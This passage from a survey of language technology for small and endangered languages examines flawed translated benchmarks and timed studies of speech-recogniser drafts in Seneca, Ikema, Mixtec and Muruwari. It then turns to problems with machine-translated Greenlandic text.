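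Some of that gap is spelling, since Xichangana usually has *sv* where Tsonga has *sw*, and some would appear between any two translators, even in the same variety. When Ali and colleagues trained an NLLB model on both varieties, its score rose from 5.81 to 12.85 in Xichangana and fell from 18.91 to 17.50 in Tsonga. This resembles the Jinghpaw result on a smaller scale, and narrow training data may again explain the loss, because all the Tsonga training sentences came from Jehovah's Witness texts. The team acknowledges that automatic scores cannot determine whether the intended speakers would accept a translation.

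### When a flawed test still ranks models correctly

Similar problems occur in other kinds of test and in languages with more resources. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined samples from 12 tests of how well language models handle Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. They found no valid items among 250 from HellaSwag, a machine-translated test of common sense, and no severely flawed items in the sample from WinoGrande, which people had translated and adapted to Iceland.

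Human involvement was not always a safeguard. The paper on Belebele, a reading test, reports relying on expert translators and using no machine translation. Yet one Icelandic question lists countries as answers, and the correct one, Turkey, appears as *kalkúnn*, the word for the bird. Researchers concluded that at least some of the translators had used machine translation.

The labels can't show how much these flaws matter. The researchers knew which tests were machine-made, and they counted an item as severely flawed if the translation was very poor, even though a model might still answer it correctly. They did not measure whether the flaws changed how the tests rank models. Rajaee and colleagues (2025), who machine-translated tests into 198 languages, defend the practice. They say the results are not yet fully reliable, but giving up on them would mean losing a way to track progress in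 languages other than English.

The best evidence on rankings comes from five widely spoken languages. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,024 papers in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*. They also compared each benchmark's ranking of 30 language models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations between the two rankings across the five languages.

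| Benchmark | Content | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Mathematics problems | 0.711 | 0.855 |
| ARC | School science questions | 0.735 | 0.818 |
| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.233 | 0.588 |
| MMLU | Questions on many subjects | 0.303 | 0.473 |
| XQuAD | Questions about a passage | 0.110 | 0.301 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that translating English tests is not enough. Their main evidence is that model rankings on CMMLU, a set of real Chinese exam questions, had a correlation of 0.682 with the votes of Chinese users, compared with 0.473 for a machine-translated version of MMLU. This comparison uses only one local test in one language. With only 30 models, the true correlation for CMMLU could easily be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.85.

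Some of their other results, however, suggest that in these languages a test's content matters more than the quality of its translation. ARC had some of the highest correlations in the study, though it was translated with Google Translate. A human-translated version of MMLU had higher correlations than the machine-translated one, but by less than 0.03 in every language. The Icelandic researchers judged only 20% of the items in one machine-translated version of ARC to be valid, and it would be useful to know whether that version still ranks models as Icelandic users would.

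Chatbot Arena votes record which answer people preferred, not whether it helped them, and Wu and colleagues note that people use the site largely for research. The correlations cover only Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, and the survey excludes translation tests, so the correlations can't show whether FLORES+ ranks Jinghpaw translation models as Jinghpaw speakers would. To find out, speakers could choose between the original and retrained models' translations of texts they want to read, without knowing which model produced which.

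## Timed transcription in Seneca, Ikema and Yan-nhangu

The Māori and Jinghpaw teams judged their tools by scores or by reading the output. A few other teams have timed people transcribing recordings of a small language, with and without a draft from a speech recogniser. Their results help show whether more accurate drafts save transcribers time and whether transcribers want that.

### The transcription bottleneck

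A professional needs three to six hours to transcribe an hour of English audio by hand, according to Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*. For endangered languages, Prud’hommeaux, Jimerson and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Supporting Endangered Language Documentation*, cite 40 hours per hour of audio for a transcript in words and 60 hours for one in individual sounds. Linguists call the resulting backlog the transcription bottleneck.

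Few people can do the transcription. Shi, Amith and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging End-to-End ASR for Endangered Language Documentation*, describe Yoloxóchitl Mixtec, a language of southern Mexico in which the syllables *nama* can form 30 words, mostly distinguished by pitch. Before 2019, only Rey Castillo García, a linguist and native speaker, could transcribe it accurately. A second native speaker still had trouble with the tones after a year of part-time training.

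A transcriber using a speech recogniser opens the recording in a program such as ELAN or Praat, which shows the sound wave above the text. The software has already cut the recording into short segments and filled each with a draft. The transcriber plays each segment and fixes the mistakes in its draft. *Easper*, a free tool by Mahmudi, Dang and colleagues (2026), lets linguists without programming skills train a recogniser on their finished transcripts, correct its drafts of new recordings, and train it again.

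Mahmudi and colleagues score drafts by character error rate (CER) because it "directly approximates the keystrokes needed for post-editing". They did not time transcribers, who also have to listen, often several times, work out what the speaker said and find the mistakes. CER would be a measure of usefulness in itself, and halving it would nearly halve the work, only if keystrokes took up most of a transcriber's time.

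The computer's speed is an even poorer measure of time saved. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Multilingual Oral History Research* (2026) reports that Whisper transcribed 12 hours and 42 minutes of recordings in five hours, less than 1% of the estimated time for manual transcription. That figure excludes checking and correction, as the paper acknowledges. If each hour of audio took people 40 hours to transcribe from scratch and 30 hours to correct from a draft (the rate Diarra and colleagues measured for Bambara), the saving would be about 24% rather than 99%.

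### Faster and more accurate transcripts in Seneca

Seneca is an Indigenous language of western New York and neighbouring parts of Ontario, with about 50 elderly first-language speakers. Prud'hommeaux and colleagues recruited five community members, all current or former participants in an adult immersion programme, and five linguists, most of whom knew little Seneca. Each person transcribed two clips of about 45 seconds from a recording of Sandra Dowdy, the elder who founded the immersion programme for young children. They typed the first clip from scratch and, after a break, corrected a speech recogniser's draft of the second.

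The recogniser was trained on only four and a half hours of speech, and its draft was poor, with a word error rate (WER) of 50.7% and a CER of 31.0%. The team scored everyone's transcripts against a careful transcript by a near-fluent speaker who did not take part. The table shows the average improvement when people worked from the draft.

| | Linguists | Community members |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in WER | 21.2 points | 9.1 points |
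| Reduction in CER | 9.8 points | 4.5 points |
| Time saved on the clip | 24.6 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Share of time saved | 47.3% | 15.5% |

All ten people made fewer errors with the draft, and nine were faster. The exception, a community member who had never used Praat before, took 3.25 minutes longer. Without that person, the community members' average saving would have been about six minutes. Even a saving of 4.3 minutes per clip would add up to nearly six hours on an hour of recording.

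The linguists probably gained more because the draft was better than what they could produce alone. Judging from the published averages, roughly 70% of the words in their unaided transcripts were wrong, compared with under 30% for the community members. One linguist said the draft correctly separated small words that they had mistaken for parts of other words. The draft had half its words wrong, so it was less accurate than the community members' own work, but it still helped most of them. One community member said it got the short words right, which reduced the typing.

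The design may exaggerate these gains. Everyone transcribed the unaided clip first, so they had already practised with Dowdy's voice and the task before starting the second. A fairer test would have given half the group the draft first. The participants also timed themselves. Clip length does not explain the saving, because the clip with the draft was slightly longer, at 73 words against 70.

A draft can also mislead someone who can't judge its accuracy. The linguistics student who knew least about Seneca produced a transcript with more wrong words than the draft, although fewer wrong characters.

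### Why most of the Seneca learners preferred to work unaided

Four of the five linguists preferred to correct drafts. Three of the five community members had found correction easier, but four preferred to transcribe from scratch.

Their reasons had little to do with the number of errors. One liked the challenge because it "really tests my knowledge and understanding of the language". Another enjoyed listening to the story and understanding it, and a third wanted to "gain a good ear" and practise writing. One learner said she would rely on the draft for children's stories translated into Seneca but would transcribe ceremonial recordings from scratch, because "that way I'm fully absorbing the meaning".

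People who transcribe in order to learn benefit partly from the time they spend doing it. A tool that saves 15% of that time may also remove some of the practice, and a perfect draft would score higher on accuracy but leave the learner nothing to work out. But the community also wants transcripts of natural speech as a cultural record and as material for its immersion programmes, and a better recogniser would produce those sooner. A language programme could reasonably use automatic drafts for its backlog and keep some recordings for learners to transcribe themselves.

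Prud'hommeaux and colleagues cite a 2003 comparison in which medical transcriptionists also preferred typing to correcting drafts, and generally took longer to correct than to type. Doctors became happier with speech recognition as it grew more accurate. Better accuracy might likewise reduce some of the Seneca learners' reluctance, such as one learner's complaint about having to double-check everything, but it would not satisfy the wish to practise. The Seneca study included only five community members, each asked after a single short clip, so it can't show how common either feeling is among Seneca learners.

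People who want practice might prefer to transcribe first and use a recogniser afterwards. Shi and colleagues had their trainee transcribe Mixtec unaided, then used a program to combine the trainee's text with the output of two recognisers by majority vote. The trainee and the recognisers tended to make different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's. On clear recordings, WER fell from 22.6% for the trainee alone to 13.8% for the combined text. On noisy ones it rose from 26.6% to 32.6%, because the recognisers did much worse than the trainee. A learner could also compare the texts and listen again wherever the recogniser's text differed from their own. Shi and colleagues did not test this, and their recognisers were trained on 92 hours of speech, about twenty times as much as the Seneca one.

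### Ikema transcribers who disagreed about spelling

Taguchi, Takubo and Chiang (2026) repeated the comparison for Ikema in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Documenting Endangered Languages*. Ikema is a language of the Miyako Islands in southern Japan, with about 1,300 speakers, most of them over 60. The team trained a recogniser to write Ikema in kana, the syllable characters of Japanese. On test recordings, it had a CER of 20.9% and a WER of 62.6%.

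Two people then transcribed the same recording, which contained just over three and a half minutes of speech. Neither was a native speaker. One had worked on Ikema for 19 years, and the other had studied it for less than a year. The expert had a draft for only the second half, and the learner had one for only the first half.

| | Without draft | With draft | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 11 min 36 s | 9 min 43 s | 16% |
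| Learner | 30 min 49 s | 25 min 0 s | 19% |

The paper reports these gains as speedups of 19% and 23%, which measure how much more work a person does in the same time. The table shows them converted to time saved, so that they can be compared with the Seneca figures.

Swapping the halves was a good precaution because, if the second half was easier, the expert's saving looks too large and the learner's too small, and combining the two cancels these errors. The combined saving is about 18%. But with only two people and under two minutes of speech in each half, a few difficult sentences could change the result. Both transcribers were also free to listen to the recording beforehand, which someone working through a new archive would not have done.

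The drafts differed from the finished transcripts by 29.6% of characters for the expert and 25.3% for the learner. But their transcripts also differed from each other, by 17.3% of characters and 46.2% of words. Ikema has no official spelling, and speakers often run words together. The expert wrote *umatti* ("come here and") as one word where the learner wrote *uma tti*. The expert also tended to leave out false starts, which the learner kept.

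One transcriber may therefore not need to correct a character that counts as an error against the other's transcript. When Taguchi and colleagues ignored minor spelling differences, the drafts' CER fell to 20.3%. Much of the remaining error reflected real variation in pronunciation, such as shortened endings that the recogniser wrote as the speaker said them. Both transcribers found the work somewhat easier with a draft, and the learner noted that the draft often got common fillers and fixed expressions right, which saved replaying and retyping them.

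These time savings benefit the transcribers. Some Ikema speakers find kana hard to read, so faster transcripts in kana might not help them, as with the speakers of Puno Quechua who can't read their language.

### Larger savings in Yan-nhangu and Mixtec

The claims are stronger for Yan-nhangu, an Aboriginal language of the Crocodile Islands in northern Australia. In *Linguistically Informed Tokenization Improves ASR for Underresourced Languages*, Daul, Tosolini and Bowern (2025) trained a speech recogniser on up to 156 minutes of recordings. Bowern, a linguist who knows the language well but is not fluent, then corrected its transcript of four minutes of speech in 20 minutes, or five minutes per minute of speech. Transcribing from scratch took her about 15 minutes per minute. They conclude that starting from a draft makes transcription three times as fast and saves about ten hours per hour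 of recording.

The 15 minutes is Bowern's estimate of her usual speed, not a timed result on similar speech. She had also transcribed the original recordings and discussed them with speakers, so she may have recognised passages that would be new to someone else. But her 20 minutes included noting every type of error, which an ordinary transcriber would not do.

Bowern's notes show that some errors affect the work more than others. The recogniser joined *mana* and *gurrku*, two small grammatical words that Yan-nhangu speakers often pronounce as one. Correcting this only requires adding a space, but WER counts it as two errors. In two other places, the draft matched the recording but not the accepted spelling, because the speaker had dropped a vowel. In three more, she could not decide between the draft and her own earlier transcript.

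Amith, Shi and Castillo García report an even larger saving for Mixtec in *End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*. They argue that projects should judge recognisers for endangered languages by the human effort they save as well as by error rates. Castillo García corrected draft transcriptions of two collections, one of people describing plants in the field and one of narratives for a documentary.

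| Recordings | CER | WER | Hours of correction per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant descriptions | 8.9% | 18.4% | 8.76 |
| Narratives | 6.1% | 15.8% | 10.28 |

Transcription from scratch would take an estimated 40 hours, so the drafts appear to save about three-quarters of the time. Even if it took only 20 hours, the drafts would have roughly halved the time.

The narratives took 17% longer to correct despite having fewer errors by both measures, so using CER to predict which collection would take longer would have given the wrong answer. Perhaps the narratives were harder to follow, or Castillo García checked them more carefully because they were for a film. One corrector and two collections are too few to tell.

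### When a draft saves no typing time

A draft might help a transcriber by making speech easier to understand or by reducing typing, and a test on Portuguese separates these two effects. Tyers and Meyer (2021), in *What shall we do with an hour of data?*, built recognisers for 31 languages from Common Voice recordings. Tyers, who speaks Spanish and Catalan and is familiar with Portuguese, transcribed 100 short Portuguese clips, half of them with a draft. His CER was 59% from scratch and 17% with a draft, which was also lower than the drafts' own CER of 27%. The drafts therefore helped him understand speech that he could hardly transcribe alone.

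The pair then measured speed with the correct transcripts in view, to imitate a native speaker who understands everything on one hearing. Correcting 50 drafts took 288 seconds for 1,932 characters, and typing 50 transcripts from scratch took 325 seconds for 2,178 characters. Both rates were 6.7 characters per second, so the drafts saved no time. The very bad drafts took most of the correction time, especially where Tyers had to change letters inside a word rather than at its edges.

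This was one person's work on a few minutes of material, and real native speakers sometimes have to listen twice. Still, it fits the results in Seneca, where the linguists, who understood least, saved by far the most time. A rough draft may help a struggling learner more than a fluent speaker who types well, so a test on learners could overstate how much a draft would help an elder.

### Why the 30% threshold moves

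A commonly cited rule for when transcribers of English should use a draft comes from *The Effects of Automatic Speech Recognition Quality on Human Transcription Latency* (Gaur, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016). In two studies with people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, Gaur and colleagues found that starting from a draft was worse than starting from nothing unless the draft's WER was below 30%. They also warn that transcribers may not realise when a draft is too inaccurate to be worth correcting.

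By that rule, the Seneca draft, with a WER of 50.7%, should have slowed people down, as should drafts from the Ikema recogniser, with its 62.6%. A simple calculation shows why the threshold might differ so much. Let *t* be the time a person takes to type one character, *s* the listening and puzzling time that a draft saves per character, *c* the time to check a character in the draft, and *k* the time to fix a wrong one. If *e* is the share of characters that need fixing, a draft saves time when

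c + e × k < t + s

or, rearranged, when *e* is below (t + s − c) / k. The figures below are invented.

| Seconds per character | Fluent typist | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Typing (t) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Listening time saved (s) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Checking (c) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Fixing an error (k) | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Highest useful share of errors | 20% | 50% |

A draft in which 30% of the characters need fixing would slow the typist down but help the learner. At 25%, the typist would still do better to delete the draft, but at 15% it would help. The same gain of five or ten points in accuracy can therefore matter a great deal or not at all, depending on who corrects the draft.

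The type of error changes *k*. A missing space takes a moment to fix, but a garbled word may take longer to repair than to retype. Prud'hommeaux and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which correction slowed considerably when a word contained many wrong characters, because people had to move the cursor and delete. A better interface can reduce correction time, and Tyers and Meyer suggest one that proposes each word separately for the user to accept or reject.

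Spelling norms change *e*. If a community accepts two spellings, a transcriber can leave either in place, so fewer characters need fixing than the CER implies. A strict norm has the opposite effect. In Yan-nhangu, Bowern had to correct the spelling of passages in which the recogniser had identified the sounds correctly.

Skill affects every term, and literacy can matter more than fluency. In the Bambara study, ten people with native proficiency corrected drafts of 53.6 hours of speech over 25 working days. Assuming eight-hour days, Diarra and colleagues calculate that the transcribers needed 36 hours per hour of audio when working at home. Three of them averaged about 30 hours when observed for a day in an office with reliable power. Schools in Mali teach in French, and six of the nine transcribers who answered a survey had studied Bambara for less than three years. The transcribers spent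 much of their effort on dialect differences and on matching sounds to a script they rarely used.

An earlier Bambara project needed about 60 hours of work per hour of audio, so drafts may have halved the time. But that project used different software and longer recordings, and the newer study did not time anyone working without a draft. The newer study also doesn't report the drafts' error rate, so its results can't be used to test the suggestion by Diallo and colleagues that correcting a draft may be slower than typing from scratch at a WER of 47%.

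### How far the error rate predicts time saved

The table puts the timed results together, with the largest savings last.

| Transcribers | Draft's CER | Time saved | Source of the unaided time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, one person with the answers in view | about 27% | 0% | Timed |
| Seneca, five community members | 31% | 16% | Self-timed |
| Ikema, one expert | 30% | 16% | Timed |
| Ikema, one learner | 25% | 19% | Timed |
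| Seneca, five linguists | 31% | 47% | Self-timed |
| Yan-nhangu, one linguist | — | 67% | Estimated |
| Mixtec narratives, one expert | 6% | 74% | Estimated |
| Mixtec plant descriptions, one expert | 9% | 78% | Estimated |

Drafts with a CER between 25% and 31% saved between none and almost half of the transcription time. Within that range, the transcriber and the task mattered more than the CER. The three largest savings all come from studies that estimated the unaided time instead of measuring it. The Mixtec drafts were also by far the most accurate, so the table doesn't show how much of the savings came from better drafts and how much may have come from overestimating the unaided time.

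Accuracy is a better predictor of usefulness when the transcribers and the material stay the same. Prud'hommeaux and colleagues cite a study of lectures in which correction took longer as the error rate rose from 10% to 25%, and another study in which drafts saved more time when the word error rate was low. An archive choosing between two recognisers for the same tapes and transcribers should therefore usually pick the one with the lower error rate, provided its errors are no harder to fix. The archive could test whether either is worth using by repeating the Ikema test with more people and a longer recording, which would take an afternoon or two.

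The recogniser's accuracy also predicts the quality of the finished transcript, at least for transcribers who would get less right on their own than the recogniser does. In both the Seneca and the Portuguese tests, people made fewer errors when they worked from a draft, even a poor one. An archive that relies on student transcribers might value the reduction in errors more than the time saved.

The Seneca team later built a recogniser with a WER close to 25%, half that of the draft in their experiment, and planned another timed study to compare drafts of high and low accuracy. They expected the better drafts to make linguists even faster and more accurate, but did not necessarily expect large gains for the community members, many of whom already transcribed well.

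## Sorting restricted recordings of Muruwari

*Automated speech tools for helping communities process restricted-access corpora for language revival* (San, Bartelds and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool for recordings of Muruwari, an Aboriginal language of north-western New South Wales. Unlike the Seneca, Ikema and Yan-nhangu recognisers, which drafted transcripts of those languages, this tool transcribes only the English spoken around the Muruwari words, so that the custodian of the recordings can decide who may hear them.

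### Jimmie Barker's tapes

Jimmie Barker (1900–1972) was the last first-language speaker of Muruwari. He began recording residents of the Brewarrina Mission in the 1920s and made many of his surviving tapes between 1968 and 1972, according to *Jimmie Barker collections*, a page from Australia's National Film and Sound Archive (NFSA). On the tapes he says Muruwari words and phrases and explains them in English. ANU School of History's *Truth-telling Muruwari Way* reports that he wanted to create a "tape dictionary" and that the tapes also contain songs, Dreaming stories and accounts of massacres. It gives the collection's length as 113 hours, while San and colleagues give 136.

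Access depends on Barker's grandson Roy Barker, a Muruwari elder who co-wrote the study. He listens to the tapes and decides which passages are for anyone, which are for the Muruwari community and which are for the family alone. In four years he had reviewed about 40 hours. At that rate, the remaining 96 hours would take nearly a decade. Copying may require separate permission. For one set of tapes from 1968, AIATSIS, the national institute that holds the collection, lets people listen freely but requires permission from a member of the Barker family to copy them.

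These restrictions rule out the usual ways of clearing a backlog. A linguist can't hire students to transcribe tapes they may have no right to hear, and uploading the tapes to a commercial transcription service would itself be sharing them. San and colleagues therefore treated privacy as a design requirement. Software makes a rough transcript, an authorised person reads it, and other people listen only to the recordings he has cleared. The project's code, CoEDL's *vad-sli-asr*, can run on a computer without a graphics processor, so a custodian can keep the audio on their own machine.

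### How the software finds and transcribes the English

The software first marks where someone is speaking. Barker often paused, and almost six hours of recordings on six tapes contained only 81 minutes of English and 22 minutes of Muruwari.

It then labels each stretch of speech as English or Muruwari. An existing classifier for 107 languages was no help, since it labelled 15% of Barker's English utterances as Welsh and only 10% as English. But the model behind it also turns each utterance into a list of numbers that describe the sound, x₁ to xₙ, and the team used these to train a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression:

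P(English) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the result is close to 1 for English and 0 for Muruwari. The team trained and tested classifiers 5,000 times on random selections of utterances. They scored each classifier with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed utterances and false alarms.

| Training examples | Mean F1 | 95% interval |
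|---|---|---|
| 1 per language | 0.66 | 0.20–0.82 |
| 5 per language | 0.84 | 0.69–0.89 |
| 10 per language | 0.87 | 0.79–0.91 |
| 50 per language | 0.90 | 0.87–0.93 |
| All 3,892 | 0.93 | 0.91–0.95 |

Ten examples per language are therefore nearly as good as thousands. Five do almost as well on average, but the result depends more on which five are chosen. The classifier only had to separate one man's English from his Muruwari, so recordings with several speakers could need more examples.

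Existing classifiers have since improved on old recordings. *On Barriers to Archival Audio Processing* (Sullivan and Abdul-Mageed, 2025) tested several on 484 mid-century UNESCO radio recordings in 20 languages, and the best, a version of Whisper, was right about the language for 91% of them. But each of those recordings was in one language, and Barker switches languages within seconds. The paper also found that software that identifies speakers by voice is less reliable when a speaker changes language, which would hinder an archive whose access rules depend on who is speaking. The average similarity between two recordings of the same person fell from 0.71 to 0.53.

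In the last step, a speech recogniser transcribes the English. The team started with a model trained largely on American speech, which had a word error rate (WER) of 36.3% on Barker's Australian English and made many of its mistakes on regional words such as "kangaroo" and "spear". Further training on 39 seconds of his speech reduced the rate to 19.1%, and training on 65 minutes reduced it to 10.1%.

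An earlier attempt needed 39 minutes of training data to reach a similar word error rate (WER) because the team had made the mistake of giving the model a new list of letters, which scrambled the connection between its outputs and the alphabet. With 13 minutes of data, the WER was still 98%. Keeping the original list avoided the problem.

The finished text is aligned with the audio, so it also works as an index. Someone who wants the Muruwari word for "tree" can search for the English word and listen to what Barker says next. The team used this index to help develop a spelling system, which Muruwari still lacks. In two recordings from 1969, Barker discusses a word list that the linguist R. H. Mathews published in 1902. The team picked words whose old spellings suggested a sound of interest, found Barker's comments on them by searching the English text, and extracted clips of his pronunciations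 for the community to consider.

### What the timed tasks measured

San and colleagues timed four annotators on three other tapes, each about half an hour long. One task was to mark where speech began and ended and which language it was in, and the other was to transcribe the English. Annotators did each task either by hand or by correcting the software's output.

| Minutes per half-hour tape | By hand | With software | Time saved |
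|---|---|---|---|
| Marking speech and language | 85.5 | 82.5 | 4% |
| Transcribing the English | 91.5 | 59.3 | 35% |
| Both | 177.0 | 141.8 | 20% |

In total, the work took 2.95 hours by hand and 2.36 hours with the software. Almost all of the time saved was in transcription. The software divided speech wherever Barker paused. He paused in the middle of English sentences as well as between languages, so the annotators had to join some pieces and split others.

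The 59.3 minutes is an average over three recognisers, and the same two annotators corrected the output of all three. The second recogniser in the table below is the early version trained on 39 minutes of Barker's speech. The third adds a model of which English words tend to follow each other, built from example sentences in a Warlpiri–English dictionary.

| Recogniser | WER | CER | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Mean |
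|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off the shelf | 36% | 22% | 55 min | 71 min | 63.0 min |
| Fine-tuned | 19% | 7% | 57 min | 54 min | 55.5 min |
| Fine-tuned, with word model | 14% | 6% | 53 min | 66 min | 59.5 min |

The WER fell by more than half between the first recogniser and the third, but the average correction time fell by only 6%. San and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning saved no meaningful amount of time. They suggest that the annotators coped with the worst drafts because they knew Barker's speech well, having spent nearly 40 hours between them correcting transcripts of it. The off-the-shelf model's WER was also only slightly above the 30% that Gaur and colleagues had proposed as the limit for a useful draft.

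With only two timings per recogniser, the test could easily have missed a saving of several minutes. The annotators also corrected the off-the-shelf drafts on one tape and the fine-tuned drafts on the other two. If the first tape was easier, the comparison understates the benefit of fine-tuning. The test did not include the most accurate recogniser, which scored 10.1%.

Part of the 35% saving in transcription may come from differences in how fast the annotators worked, because annotators 1 and 2 did all the typing from scratch and annotators 3 and 4 did all the correcting. Having each person do both, as in the Ikema test, would have reduced this problem.

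### Why a Muruwari benchmark would miss the benefit

On a test set of Muruwari speech, the tool would produce no words, so every word in the reference would count as a deletion and the WER would be 100%, the same as for software that did nothing. Muruwari's score on the GlobalBench leaderboard would not change either, because GlobalBench gives a utility of zero to any language without a test set. A better Muruwari recogniser would improve these scores, but training it would require transcribed Muruwari, and the language has no settled spelling.

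Scoring the parts of the tool separately was still useful because it revealed that the classifier mistook Barker's English for Welsh and showed how few examples a replacement needed. But the English WER predicted correction time poorly, and none of the scores measured whether the transcripts helped Roy Barker decide who could hear a tape.

The 20% saving doesn't measure that either, because it applies to annotators working on recordings they already have permission to hear. At the measured rates, they would save about 113 hours of work by processing all 96 remaining hours. The custodian might gain much more. Judging from the six tapes, those 96 hours contain roughly 22 hours of English, or about 156,000 words at 120 words a minute. He could read that many words in 13 hours at 200 words a minute. Both speeds are assumptions, and he would still have to listen to any passage that looked doubtful.

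San and colleagues did not time the custodian's review. He reviews ten hours of recordings a year, which is less than 15 minutes a week, so playing time alone can't explain the pace. If he spends most of the time consulting relatives, or has little time free for the work, a transcript may not shorten the decade-long review by much.

A transcript could also lead Roy Barker to clear restricted material by mistake. A story told entirely in Muruwari leaves no English text, and a recogniser may garble the family name that would have warned him. Holding back a harmless tape by mistake means some extra listening, but once people have heard a restricted story, nobody can undo it. The 40 hours already reviewed could be used to measure this risk. Another authorised member of the family could read the software's transcripts of those tapes, decide on access, and compare the decisions with Barker's. The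 share of restricted passages that the reader caught would be an accuracy score that reflects how well the tool serves its purpose.

It is also unclear how much learning material the tool has helped to produce. Roy Barker planned an online portal and a talking dictionary. The Australian government gave the Australian National University A$165,000 towards an audio-based dictionary and a podcast series, according to the Department of Infrastructure, Transport, Regional Development, Communications and the Arts' *Muruwari Ngulli Yaandibu (Muruwari we speak)* (2022). The grant ran until March 2024, but its record describes only these plans and no results. San's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists no later study of the tapes. Roy Barker has since donated the originals to AIATSIS, whose acting head said the arrangement covers intellectual property rights and access for the family and the public, according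 to Central News' *The voices of Jimmie Barker* (2023).

### A word-spotting app for Kunwok speakers

Le Ferrand, Bird and Besacier (2022), in *Learning From Failure*, also looked for a way to avoid transcribing an Aboriginal language, Kunwok, in full, but their tool needed speakers to do a new kind of work. Kunwok has about 2,500 speakers in Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, and the number is growing. Few of them write it, so the team built an app that required no writing. Software searched recordings for a particular word, and the app played the word and then a sentence the software had flagged as containing it. The speaker pressed thumbs up if the word was there and thumbs down if it wasn't. The team hoped that many such answers would produce partial transcripts and better software, which would need less correction.

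Three people tried the app in the town of Gunbalanya and three in the remote community of Manmoyi, in paid sessions of about 15 minutes. Only one of the six understood the task immediately. A man in his twenties translated what he heard, never pressed the thumbs buttons, and later said he thought the researchers were testing his memory. Another participant judged whether the word and the sentence made sense together. The app played him a word meaning "dislike" or "wrong" and then a sentence meaning "it tasted sweet". He made up a story about someone who refuses a food, then tries it and likes it, and he called the pair good.

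Some pairs had no clear answer. In one, the app played *karrikadjung* ("we follow it") and then a sentence containing *karrikadjuy* ("we followed"), the same verb in another tense. The researchers struggled to explain what they wanted because they had no Kunwok words for "word" and "sentence".

Better accuracy probably would not have made the app succeed. The word was present in 57% of the pairs in Gunbalanya but only about 10% in Manmoyi. The researchers think the poor matches made the second trial harder, but they doubt that accuracy was the main problem, because people translated and told stories in both places. They also predict that it would be hard to motivate people to check a system that was right 90% of the time. Evidence from six participants in two different communities isn't enough to settle the point, and a clearer introduction might have helped some of them.

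Le Ferrand and colleagues suggest removing the button that plays the single word, keeping to one story, and playing its sentences in order. But they conclude that changes like these would not fix the biggest flaw, which was that the task served the researchers' goals rather than the speakers'. Community members cared about preserving knowledge, getting access to archival recordings, and learning to read and write. The researchers call for completely reshaping the method, with speakers as teachers.

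The Muruwari tool avoided this problem because Roy Barker was already sorting the tapes, and the tool gave him English text to help. But there is better evidence about users of the app that failed. Le Ferrand and colleagues describe what each participant did with it, while San and colleagues do not report how Barker used the transcripts or what he thought of them.

The Kunwok team continued with word spotting in *Fashioning Local Designs from Generic Speech Technologies in an Australian Aboriginal Community* (2022). The paper starts from the gap between researchers' motives and conditions in northern Australia, and builds the technology into an activity with Aboriginal participants. In *Learning Through Transcription*, Bettinson and Bird designed a prototype that lets learners and speakers annotate recordings together, partly to support language learning. A tool like this might suit the Seneca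 learners who preferred to transcribe by hand for the practice.

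## Machine-written text in Greenlandic and Plains Cree

Mistakes in the Muruwari transcripts reached only people with permission to read them. Machine-written text published in a small language reaches learners, who may not be able to tell a real word from an invented one.

### Why Wikimedia closed the Greenlandic edition

Greenlandic, also called Kalaallisut, is an official language with roughly 60,000 speakers. On 12 September 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation's Language Committee, which decides which languages have their own Wikipedia, accepted a proposal to close the Greenlandic one. A committee member gave the reasons in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*. Only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades, and the site had barely grown in the previous five years. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had used experimental Greenlandic translation programs,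 and more recently AI tools such as Google Translate, which often produced nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete such text.

Outsiders must therefore have written most of the site. The committee did not say how many articles were machine-translated or give examples of their mistakes. The site grew so little that there may not have been many such articles, but one person had to deal with all of them.

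Translation software was only part of the problem. The site had never attracted more than a couple of Greenlandic writers, and the committee also mentioned a seemingly negative attitude to it in Greenland. Perfect translation software could have filled the site with readable articles without attracting any editors.

The remaining articles go to the Incubator, where volunteers develop an edition until the committee considers it ready. The edition in Nawat, a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, spent 16 years in the Incubator before becoming an official Wikipedia in January 2026. According to Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026), the project lay dormant for much of that time, until a group revived it by training and organising contributors. Approval requires evidence that the project is viable and that the language's community wants it, so a good translation tool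 would not be enough.

### What people in Nuuk find wrong with the translations

The best source for examples of the mistakes is a bachelor's thesis from the University of Greenland, *AI oversættelsespraksis* (Lorentzen, 2026). Lorentzen interviewed one person at each of four workplaces in Nuuk, the capital, and compared three published translations from Danish with machine translations of the same texts.

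The translator at the broadcaster KNR considers the software unusable for translating into Greenlandic because the word order always comes out muddled. The translator sees few errors in translations from Greenlandic to Danish, though KNR still revises every text. At Air Greenland, staff use a program called Nutserisoq to translate short internal news items into Greenlandic. They find something to correct every time, and they leave annual reports to professional translators. The government's translation office does not yet use AI translation.

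Lorentzen had Nutserisoq translate a passage on fisheries management. The translation kept all the content but followed Danish word order and used *aammattaaq*, which doubles the word for "and". It also left the abbreviation TAC (total allowable catch) unchanged, where the human translator had written a Greenlandic term. A Greenlandic reader could work out the meaning, but a learner could pick up Danish sentence structure from it.

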